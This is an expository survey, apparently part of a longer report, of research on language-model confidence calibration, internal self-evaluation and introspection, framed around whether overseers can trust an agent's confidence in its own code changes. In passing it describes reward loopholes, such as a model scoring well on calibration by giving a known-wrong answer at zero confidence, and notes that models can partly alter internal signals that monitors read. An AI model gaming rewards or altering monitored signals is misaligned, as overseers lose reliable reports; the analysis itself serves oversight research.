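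A recent experiment gives an example of poor calibration with useful ranking. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. They then excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was defective. The probabilities for the remaining 87 implied about 54 solutions, but the model found 9. Its ECE was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time.

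Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75 (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the 17, but should not have expected the model to solve most of them. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often gave high probabilities to problems where it had spotted a structure it could exploit, but that it repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of the problem as a full proof. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, some of which shared a method.

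AUROC can change with task difficulty as well as with the quality of the confidence, which is a drawback when comparing models of different ability. Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, where d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves of evidence, one for each kind. A reviewer who flags 84% of faulty changes and 16% of correct ones has a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the reviewer's confidence ratings if the reviewer based them on all the evidence behind the decisions. If this reviewer's meta-d′ is 1, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, so the ratings have lost half of the available sensitivity. Liu and colleagues also describe newer measures from information theory that rely less on the bell curves.

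### Four ways of getting an estimate

The estimate that needs the least extra computation is the probability of the tokens in the model's answer, which the network has already computed. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of "B". For a longer answer, the evaluator combines several token probabilities, for example by taking their geometric mean so that length alone doesn't make an answer look doubtful. The result still depends on wording. If a model divides its probability between "29 February" and "leap day", each looks uncertain even though they mean the same thing. Written reasoning makes an answer look more certain, because a model that has just generated an argument for an answer will give it a high probability even if the argument is bad. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues avoided the wording problem by showing a model an answer, asking whether it was true and reading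 the probability of the token "true".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose token probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave its choices an average probability of 0.973 over 554 decisions in a collaborative task, but only 53% of them were correct. Flattening all the probabilities by one fixed factor cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157, while the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.644 to 0.623. Rescaling corrected much of the calibration error but, as with the constant 0.8, did not improve discrimination.

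Many commercial services do not supply token probabilities at all, but anyone can ask a model to state its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-3.5-turbo's stated numbers were better calibrated than its token probabilities, and that they improved when the model listed several possible answers first. The way of asking makes a difference:

- An evaluator can request a percentage or a phrase. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models choose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers convert into evenly spaced numbers. Nothing guarantees that the phrases are evenly spaced in the models' use of them.
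- The request can come before or after the reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) treats these as different estimates, because a number given afterwards can draw on the reasoning and the answer.
- Other instructions in the prompt can shift the number. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, added payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, plus a few principles about honesty and evidence. On questions about little-known facts, GPT-5 mini's ECE fell from 0.172 to 0.104 with no change to the model itself.

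A third method is to run the model many times and see how often it gives the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar refined this in 2023 with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Suppose we ask the billing agent ten times on which date invoices fail. It writes "29 February" four times, "Feb 29" three times, "leap day" once and "31 December" twice. Entropy is −Σ P ln P, where P is the share of each answer. The entropy is 1.28 if we count the four wordings separately, but 0.50 if we group them into two meanings with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the answers agree more than their wording suggests. In practice a second language model usually does the grouping, by judging whether each of two answers implies the other.

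Repeated sampling requires a separate run for each sample. An agent that gives the same answer in eight of ten samples may be right more or less than 80% of the time, so an evaluator has to use past results to establish how agreement relates to accuracy.

Finally, an evaluator can use labelled examples to train a predictor of whether the model's answers are correct. The predictor can be a linear probe on the model's activations, a second model that reads the question and the answer, or a trained head, which is an added output layer that may be trained together with parts of the network.

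Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using one model with 7 billion parameters. They had trained it with a reward for right answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Source of the estimate | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
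|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separately trained model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

On HotpotQA, the linear probe came close to the constant model above. Its average confidence was about right, but it had little ability to pick out errors. Token probabilities ranked the answers best but were far too high. Both trained estimators had much larger calibration errors on unfamiliar questions, where the linear probe also lost most of its advantage over stated confidence. A probe that works well on last year's billing changes may therefore mislead users when the company moves the agent to payroll.

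### Figures for recent models

The best recent models state their confidence more usefully than that 7-billion-parameter model did, at least on exam questions. Cacioli (2026, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*) asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exams. The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also varied by subject, averaging 0.750 on applied and professional questions and about 0.66 on natural science and formal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science.

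A model's AUROC can rise without its self-assessment improving. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, but Cacioli found that the newer model had mostly learned to answer questions the older one had got confidently wrong. Its average confidence on its new errors was still 90.8. On errors shared by Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, however, confidence fell from 89.1 in the older model to 81.2 in the newer one. An overseer would value this drop in confidence more, because it makes the remaining errors easier to catch.

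The measurement can also go wrong. In the first version of the atlas, GPT-oss-120B seemed to have an odd confidence profile and a low AUROC of 0.530 because a program recorded 50 whenever it failed to find a number in the reply, which happened 980 times in 1,500. Excluding those entries, the AUROC was 0.800.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 private four-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores of the 15 models, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest at 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always reporting 25%.

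One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the top models. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had reported their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Varying confidence between questions therefore improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by about 0.04. On this small test, the volunteer's confidence was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and Gemini reached a similar score because it answered more questions correctly.

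Results on other tasks are less encouraging. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported an average confidence of 98.5 on 123 answers, of which 82.9% were right. In a version of the task with buried evidence, the model gave five answers a confidence between 60 and 89, and only one of them was right. Its rare low scores were useful warnings, but it gave most of its wrong answers a confidence of 90 or more. Claude Fable 5's confidence scores were more spread out.

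*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on matching answers to the ages of their authors. Claude Fable 5's confidence had a weak positive correlation with being right (0.12). For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 the correlation was negative, so they were slightly less likely to be right when they were more confident. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed so close to 88 that it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It was easier to tell from a confidence report which model had produced it than whether the answer was right.

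A more capable model is not necessarily better calibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than an open model with 32 billion parameters, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125). All these models already have successors, and in October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at the top of the index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models. A company that relies on a new model's confidence would have to measure calibration again, on its own kind of task.

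### Agreement is not correctness

Suppose the billing agent treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. Its code will then accept February 29, 2100, a date that doesn't exist. If the company samples ten solutions, all ten may contain this mistake, and their token probabilities may also be high. Farquhar and colleagues, who tested semantic entropy in 2024, therefore presented it as a way to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, not systematic ones.

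Training a model on its own record might seem to solve this, because the record includes the systematic errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested how far it does. They took 10 fairly small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and used multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question they recorded two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

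consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M the number of options. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option.

The researchers then trained a copy of each model, with an added linear probe, to predict the original's accuracy on a question before the original answered it. After training, the copies could no longer answer questions, but the originals were unchanged. To test whether the skill carried over to new topics, they trained on some topics and tested on others. The models' stated confidence before training correlated with accuracy at 0.04, and the probe's predictions after training correlated at 0.73. Part of the increase may come from reading a probe instead of asking the model to state its confidence.

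The average combines two different abilities, predicting accuracy and predicting consistency. On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, the predictions followed accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions, for example, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new specialties, the same model's predictions followed consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested the models on science or medicine. The further an individual question was from the training data, the more the prediction resembled consistency.

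A predictor that follows a model's consistency will miss consistent errors. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to option B and 0.01 to each of three others. Its consistency is about 0.88. If B is correct, its accuracy is 0.97, and a prediction of 0.88 is close. If C is correct, its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is still 0.88, because the formula doesn't take into account which option is correct. The predictor will report 0.88 in both cases. In the medical test, the trained predictor never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although the true accuracy on many questions was close to 0.

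Yax and colleagues suggest that tracking consistency is like first-person knowledge, because a model can read its consistency from its own state for any question. Tracking accuracy is more like an outsider's knowledge, which comes from seeing how a model performs on certain topics and is of little use on others. Consistency tracking appeared earlier in training, and it persisted when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, where accuracy tracking largely disappeared. A model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and its state may not differ between the two.

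The study covers models that answered directly, without written reasoning, and all were much smaller than the leading commercial models. A model that reasons at length might find that 2100 breaks its rule. But that reasoning would add new evidence, as a calendar test would, and the consistency of the original answer would still not have indicated the error.

### The incentive to guess

Some overconfidence comes from how developers train and test models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares models to students taking an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of gaining a point and loses nothing if wrong. Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The model that always guesses will score about 70, with 30 errors.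 The model that writes "I don't know" 40 times will score 60, with no errors, and rank lower on the leaderboard.

The paper examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for an answer with some errors. The paper argues that adding a few tests for false statements would not help much because developers would still compete on the main scores, so the main tests would have to penalise wrong answers.

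Some evaluators have begun to do this. Version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index weights accuracy on a set of factual questions at 10% and avoiding false answers to them at 5%, though most of the index still depends on getting tasks right. Artificial Analysis (2026) also publishes a Decision Index, whose new headline score gives more than 50 points for a right answer and fewer than 50 for a wrong one. The model's confidence determines where the score falls within each range.

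*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that false statements come from pretraining as well as from guessing, even when the training text has no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A well-calibrated model can still make these errors, because it assigns low probabilities to the birthdays it produces. The grading gives developers a reason to train models that state such birthdays anyway.

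A 1-or-0 reward has a similar effect on confidence itself. Imagine a question on which X is right 70% of the time and Y 30%, and let q be the probability that the model gives to X. If the model answers by drawing from these probabilities, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty, although the correct probability is 0.7. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a simple correction: subtract from the reward the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. If c is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, the average push on the model's parameters becomes

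Σ p(c − p)∇ln p = Σ (c − p)∇p = −½ ∇ Σ (p − c)²,

where the sums run over the options. The last expression is half the slope of the Brier score, so training now moves the model towards the honest 0.7.

### Rewards for calibration

Models that write out their reasoning usually state their confidence as a number after the answer, and developers can reward that number too. Damani and colleagues add the two goals together. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives a model

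R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by reporting q = p, and then earns p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A model scored only on calibration could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Adding the reward for correctness closes this loophole for the Brier score but not for every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic score, an answer honestly reported at 50% confidence would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0 would earn 0.

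The RLCR reward can also be derived from the threshold rule. Suppose an evaluator draws a threshold τ at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers if its confidence q is at least τ. On the scale used earlier, it scores 1 − τ if right, −τ if wrong and 0 if it abstains. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer scores q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2. The RLCR reward is exactly twice these amounts, so training with it gives all thresholds equal weight, and nobody has to choose G and L beforehand. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves a more general link between rewards that resist such loopholes and the explicit thresholds proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

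In the HotpotQA experiment, RLCR reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. Damani and colleagues asked the RLCR model to analyse its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence. Without that analysis the ECE was 0.09, so most of the reduction came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only to 0.34.

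Other researchers have varied this training method. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier penalty directly to the probabilities a model assigns to the numbers from 0 to 100, without reinforcement learning. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward for correctness minus the Brier penalty, and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

The gains shrink on unfamiliar material, as expected from the results on self-prediction. On the six other datasets, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.46 to 0.21. An error of 0.21 is still large for a company whose thresholds are 0.85 and 0.9. When Damani and colleagues sampled several incompatible answers to the same question from these datasets, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 1, although at most one could be right.

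## Whether a model judges its answers by a separate internal process

Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy without revealing how the model arrives at that confidence. The confidence may only reflect how strongly the model favoured the answer when choosing it, or the model may evaluate the answer again after completing it. Only a second evaluation could show an overseer that a different answer now looks better.

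### First-order and second-order confidence

Confidence is first-order if the signal that picks the answer also sets the confidence, and second-order if it comes from a partly independent evaluation of the answer. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) works out the difference mathematically for human decisions.

Suppose a woman watches a cloud of dots and has to say whether it is drifting left or right. Her evidence is a number x, which averages +1 when the dots drift right and −1 when they drift left, with random noise of standard deviation 1. She says "right" if x is positive and "left" if it is negative, and she is correct 84% of the time.

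If her confidence is first-order, she gets it from x as well. When both directions are equally common, the probability that the dots are drifting right is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 0.4 she says "right" with a confidence of 0.69, and at x = −0.4 she says "left" with the same confidence. Her confidence can't fall below 0.5, because she always chooses the direction the evidence favours. She is sometimes wrong, but she can't detect from x when she is.

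Now suppose her confidence depends on a second signal, with noise of the same size but independent of the first. The first signal is −0.4, so she says "left", but the second is 1.5, which by itself favours "right" by about 20 to 1. Her answer is also evidence, because she says "left" 84% of the time when the dots drift left and 16% of the time when they drift right, which favours "left" by about 5.3 to 1. Together, the second signal and her answer favour "right" by about 3.8 to 1, so her confidence in "left" should be 0.21, meaning she can tell that she probably made a mistake.

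The more noise the two signals share, the fewer mistakes she will notice, and if the signals are identical, her confidence is first-order again. Fleming and Daw also describe a simpler case, in which evidence keeps arriving after she answers and she adds it to what she already had. She can notice mistakes this way too, and Fleming and Daw treat it as a special case of the second-order model. So if a system detects its own errors, its confidence must draw on something besides the signal behind its choice, but that could just be more time spent on the same question.

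In a language model, the closest thing to first-order confidence is the probability of the tokens in the answer. If the program always picks the most probable token, a model whose stated confidence only restated these probabilities would have no basis for rejecting its own answer, because each token was more probable than any alternative at that point.

### When stated confidence forms

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for where stated confidence originates inside Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the answer the model had produced earlier, a line break, an instruction to rate that answer with one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a colon. The model then wrote its rating without any reasoning.

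The line break is useful because, at each position, the network can use only the text up to that point. At the line break, it has the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If confidence is already present there, it formed before the request. If the network works out its confidence only when asked, confidence should first appear at the final colon.

The researchers began with steering, using a "confidence" direction computed as the difference between Gemma's average activations for the 25 answers it had rated highest and for the 25 it had rated lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's stated confidence rose when they added this vector at the line break and fell when they subtracted it. The effects were strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. Steering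 at the token right after the line break, a control, had no effect.

Steering the activations at the last token before the answer also did not change the confidence rating. Those activations determine the first token of the answer, so steering them should have changed the rating if stated confidence were a readout of the signal that picks the answer.

Steering might push a network into states that it never reaches on its own, so Kumaran and colleagues also moved activations that had occurred naturally. In patching, they first replaced the answer tokens with an average of other answers, and Gemma's confidence dropped to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activations at only the line break, in layer 25, brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the control position brought back none. In noising, they replaced the activations at the line break with an average over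 confident and unconfident trials, which partly disrupted the ratings.

The line break could still be storing the answer itself, from which the network could calculate a confidence later. To test this, the researchers swapped the line break's activations between questions. Inserting activations from a question with a low confidence rating into one with a high rating lowered the high rating, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised a low rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so the line break must carry information about confidence that the network can use outside the original question.

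Finally, they traced the path of the information by blocking attention, which lets one position read from another. Blocking the final colon from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control. In a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon from reading the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, and this effect peaked about 6 to 8 layers earlier. So the network appears to collect information about the answer at the line break and retrieve it at the colon to state a rating. In the original long prompt, blocking the direct link between the colon and the line break had no effect, probably because the more than one hundred tokens between them could pass the information on.

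The stored information included more than the token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together accounted for 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. The activations at the line break accounted for a further 38%.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that the model forms a partly distinct evaluation before anyone asks for it. They don't show that a separate module produces it, since the evaluation runs through the same layers and weights that produce answers. Kumaran and colleagues regard this evaluation as the main, but possibly not the only, route to a confidence rating in the settings they tested. A distinct evaluation is not necessarily accurate. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, while the average token probability, which needs no second evaluation, reached 0.75. Since the two measures overlap so little,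 an overseer who can see both might do better by combining them.

The main pattern also appeared when Gemma gave numbers from 0 to 100, when it answered mathematics and exam questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, was a partial exception. Patching and swapping at the line break worked, but noising there had no effect. Information about confidence had built up over the written reasoning and was about as strong at the last token of the reasoning as at the line break, so the network could still get it from the reasoning when the line break was noised. An engineer may not be able to remove this information at any single place in a model that reasons at length.

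Nobody has tested whether coding agents work in the same way for changes like the leap-year fix. If they do, the billing agent would already have an estimate of whether its eleven lines are correct by the time it finishes writing them. Asking for the number in a discarded copy of the conversation would not remove that estimate from the original.

### Noticing and correcting errors

A second-order evaluation should sometimes conflict with the model's answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in Gemma. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and had it answer again.

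Gemma approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would approve about 91, of which about 17 are wrong, and reject about 9, of which about 8 are wrong. A rejection is therefore a strong reason to check an answer, while an approval only raises the chance that the answer is right from 75.5% to about 82%.

Gemma's verdicts did not come from token probabilities alone. Among the wrong answers, these probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), but its earlier stated confidence predicted this much better (0.74). A probe at the line break, before the network had processed the request for a verdict, predicted the verdict better still. Gemma's stated confidence seems to reflect only part of the information in its activations about its coming verdict.

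The second attempt raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. The program always picked the most probable token, so this gain did not come from random sampling. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. Only about a third of these new answers were right.

Neither stated confidence nor the strength of the verdict could predict which corrections would work. The probe at the line break did a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61 on the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. When the researchers substituted their own wrong answers, similar probes reached 0.81 to 0.86. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the internal signal also contains information about whether the model knows a better answer. The effect is small for a model's own mistakes, which matter more in practice.

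They compare answering to recall and judging the answer to recognition. A person asked for the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" and then realise on hearing the word that it is wrong. The comparison also suggests that the process fails when the agent has learned something false. An agent with a wrong leap-year rule would recall the rule and then recognise it as familiar, so neither step would catch the mistake.

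Patching gave further evidence that the line break matters. When the researchers erased the answer, Gemma could no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the line break alone in layer 30 recovered about 74% of this ability. But erasing only the line break from an intact prompt changed nothing, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. Erasing both did more damage in the middle layers than erasing that token alone. The results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B.

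Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers than at rejecting its own. Its sensitivity (d′) was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible substitutes and 5.08 for unrelated ones. This is unsurprising, since Gemma's own mistakes are the wrong answers it was most likely to give. But it means the evaluation works on answers the model never chose.

### Whether a model knows more than an outsider

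If the evaluation depends on how well an answer fits a question, another model that reads the same question and answer might judge the answer just as well. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues that research on self-estimated correctness often confuses evaluating content with knowing one's own state. A good chemist can spot mistakes in a student's exam without knowing anything about the student's mind, and could mark their own old exams the same way.

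Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. You can tell that you have a headache without observing your own behaviour, while your doctor has to rely on what you say and do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a similar hypothesis about language models, that a model questioned in the right way can access internal variables that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. The usual test is to give an outside model the same evidence and see whether it does worse.

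In an experiment by Binder and colleagues that van Duijn and colleagues describe, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations was more accurate than a second model trained on the same records of that behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a related advantage for explanations. A model's explanation of one answer was more useful for predicting its other answers than an explanation from a different family of models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, had it too.

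Other experiments found no advantage. For *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can tell their own "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly they choose tokens. A model that reported its temperature after writing a sentence was guessing from the sentence's style, and other models could guess just as accurately from the same text.

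The most relevant question for oversight is whether a model has information about its own correctness that other models lack. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because Llama gets about 78% of such questions right, so predicting success every time would have scored about the same.

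In a second, more informative comparison, Xiao and colleagues also showed the predictors Llama's answers, and Qwen predicted which were correct better than Llama did. Qwen is the stronger model and can answer more of the questions correctly, which helped its predictions more than having written the answers helped Llama's.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, offer an explanation for some of the conflicting results. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over all questions, the two kinds of probe did about equally well. But on about 80% of factual questions, the models they compared were either both right or both wrong, so a probe using the other model's activations could succeed by detecting whether that other model knew the answer.

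Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes of a model's own activations now had a small advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. If the outside probe had an AUROC of 0.60, for example, the model's own probe would have 0.62. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones. There was no advantage in mathematics, and the outside probes did better on one set of school problems.

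This makes sense if each model has memorised a somewhat different set of facts, whereas anyone who reads a mathematical problem can see how difficult it is. Ashuach and colleagues did not test code. Fixing a leap-year bug presumably takes both recall and reasoning, since the agent has to remember the calendar rule and apply it correctly. The study also used probes, so even where private information exists, a model may not be able to put it into words.

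Some researchers doubt that success on such tests would amount to introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states that an observer could not infer from the input, and the model must represent those states as its own, not merely be affected by them. The paper points out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number became too large, and would often be right without monitoring anything. The second condition is stricter than Fleming and Daw's definition, which requires only that two signals be partly independent. The evaluation inside Gemma fits that definition but has not been shown to meet the second condition.

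Researchers at Anthropic steered Claude models towards a concept by changing their activations, and the models sometimes appeared to detect this, reporting that something had interfered with them. Singh and colleagues re-examined this result by adding a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open-weight models often reported interference in this condition too, which suggests that they noticed something unusual but could not tell where it came from.

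They could not run this test on the Claude models themselves, because only Anthropic has the necessary access. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of such experiments and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models, so developers with access to stronger models would have to show that theirs are different. Models can also alter, to some extent, internal signals that others read, but Singh and colleagues question whether this involves introspection.

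An outside model can also have an advantage if it learns from a record of past results. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the right and wrong answers of eight models, including Gemma 3 27B. Qwen then predicted which of Gemma's exam answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.865 and a calibration error of 0.03. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.738 and a calibration error of 0.16, although Gemma has more than three times as many parameters. Qwen's predictions were less reliable on a new set of questions, but a small sample of labelled answers from that set restored its calibration. A company that has kept the test results of past changes could train such a predictor and compare its predictions with the company's agent's own estimates.

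### Estimates of general ability

In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) found little sign that the leading models of December 2026 had a realistic idea of their overall capability, which a model could have even if it judged single answers poorly. Without a system prompt to tell them, Claude and OpenAI models could usually name their family, but not their size class or version. Claude Fable 5.2, among the strongest models available, and Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, estimated similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Recent models generally underestimated themselves.

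Variengien also gave the models web access and let them write and run code to test themselves, but they hardly revised their estimates. When they did, it was mostly because they worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must be a model released after that date. The experiments were quick, but they fit Variengien's explanation that the models have read a great deal about earlier AI systems and seem to rely on that more than on evidence from their own performance.

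*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, a 2026 paper, found the opposite error on individual tasks, with every model it tested overestimating its chance of success. Most models could still predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting their own success, except among the Claude models.

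The two findings concern different models and different questions, so they need not conflict. A model may rate its general abilities at the level of a weaker generation and still give each task a high chance of success. If the billing company replaces its agent with a stronger one, the new agent may describe its abilities as though it were the old one, yet report 0.95 confidence in a change it should have doubted. The company therefore could not decide which permissions to give the agent by asking how capable it is.

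## Whether models act on their own confidence

If the billing agent estimates how likely its fix is to be correct before anyone asks, it may also use that estimate, for example to decide whether to rerun its tests. A company that reads out the estimate would then be reading something that affects what the agent does. The company might also gain less from its own release rule. If the agent already applied the company's threshold to its own confidence without error, it would itself send every doubtful change to the reviewer, and the rule would never change an outcome.

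Most experiments on this use abstention or delegation, because both leave a clear record: the model either answers or it doesn't.

### Offering a model a way out

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes a four-phase experiment. The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and wrote four options for each, one right and three wrong. For the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the wrong options were Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and Golden Gate. The main models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 80B and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

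In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, then used 1,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities to match accuracy as closely as possible. Since the models could not yet abstain, a decision to abstain could not have influenced these probabilities.

In Phase 2, the researchers asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, which was untrue, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

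The researchers then asked how well Phase 1 confidence predicted these abstentions. At average question difficulty, their model amounts to

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − T)/τ)),

where C is the confidence from Phase 1. T is the implicit threshold, the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and τ measures how gradual the change is around it. For GPT-4o, T was about 0.77 and τ about 0.20. By this formula it abstains on 73% of questions at a confidence of 0.57 and still on 27% at 0.97, whereas the billing company's rule switches from "always review" to "always merge" at exactly 0.9. The value of T is less certain than two digits suggest. It comes from a regression that includes question difficulty, and the published coefficients for confidence alone put GPT-4o's threshold at about 0.56.

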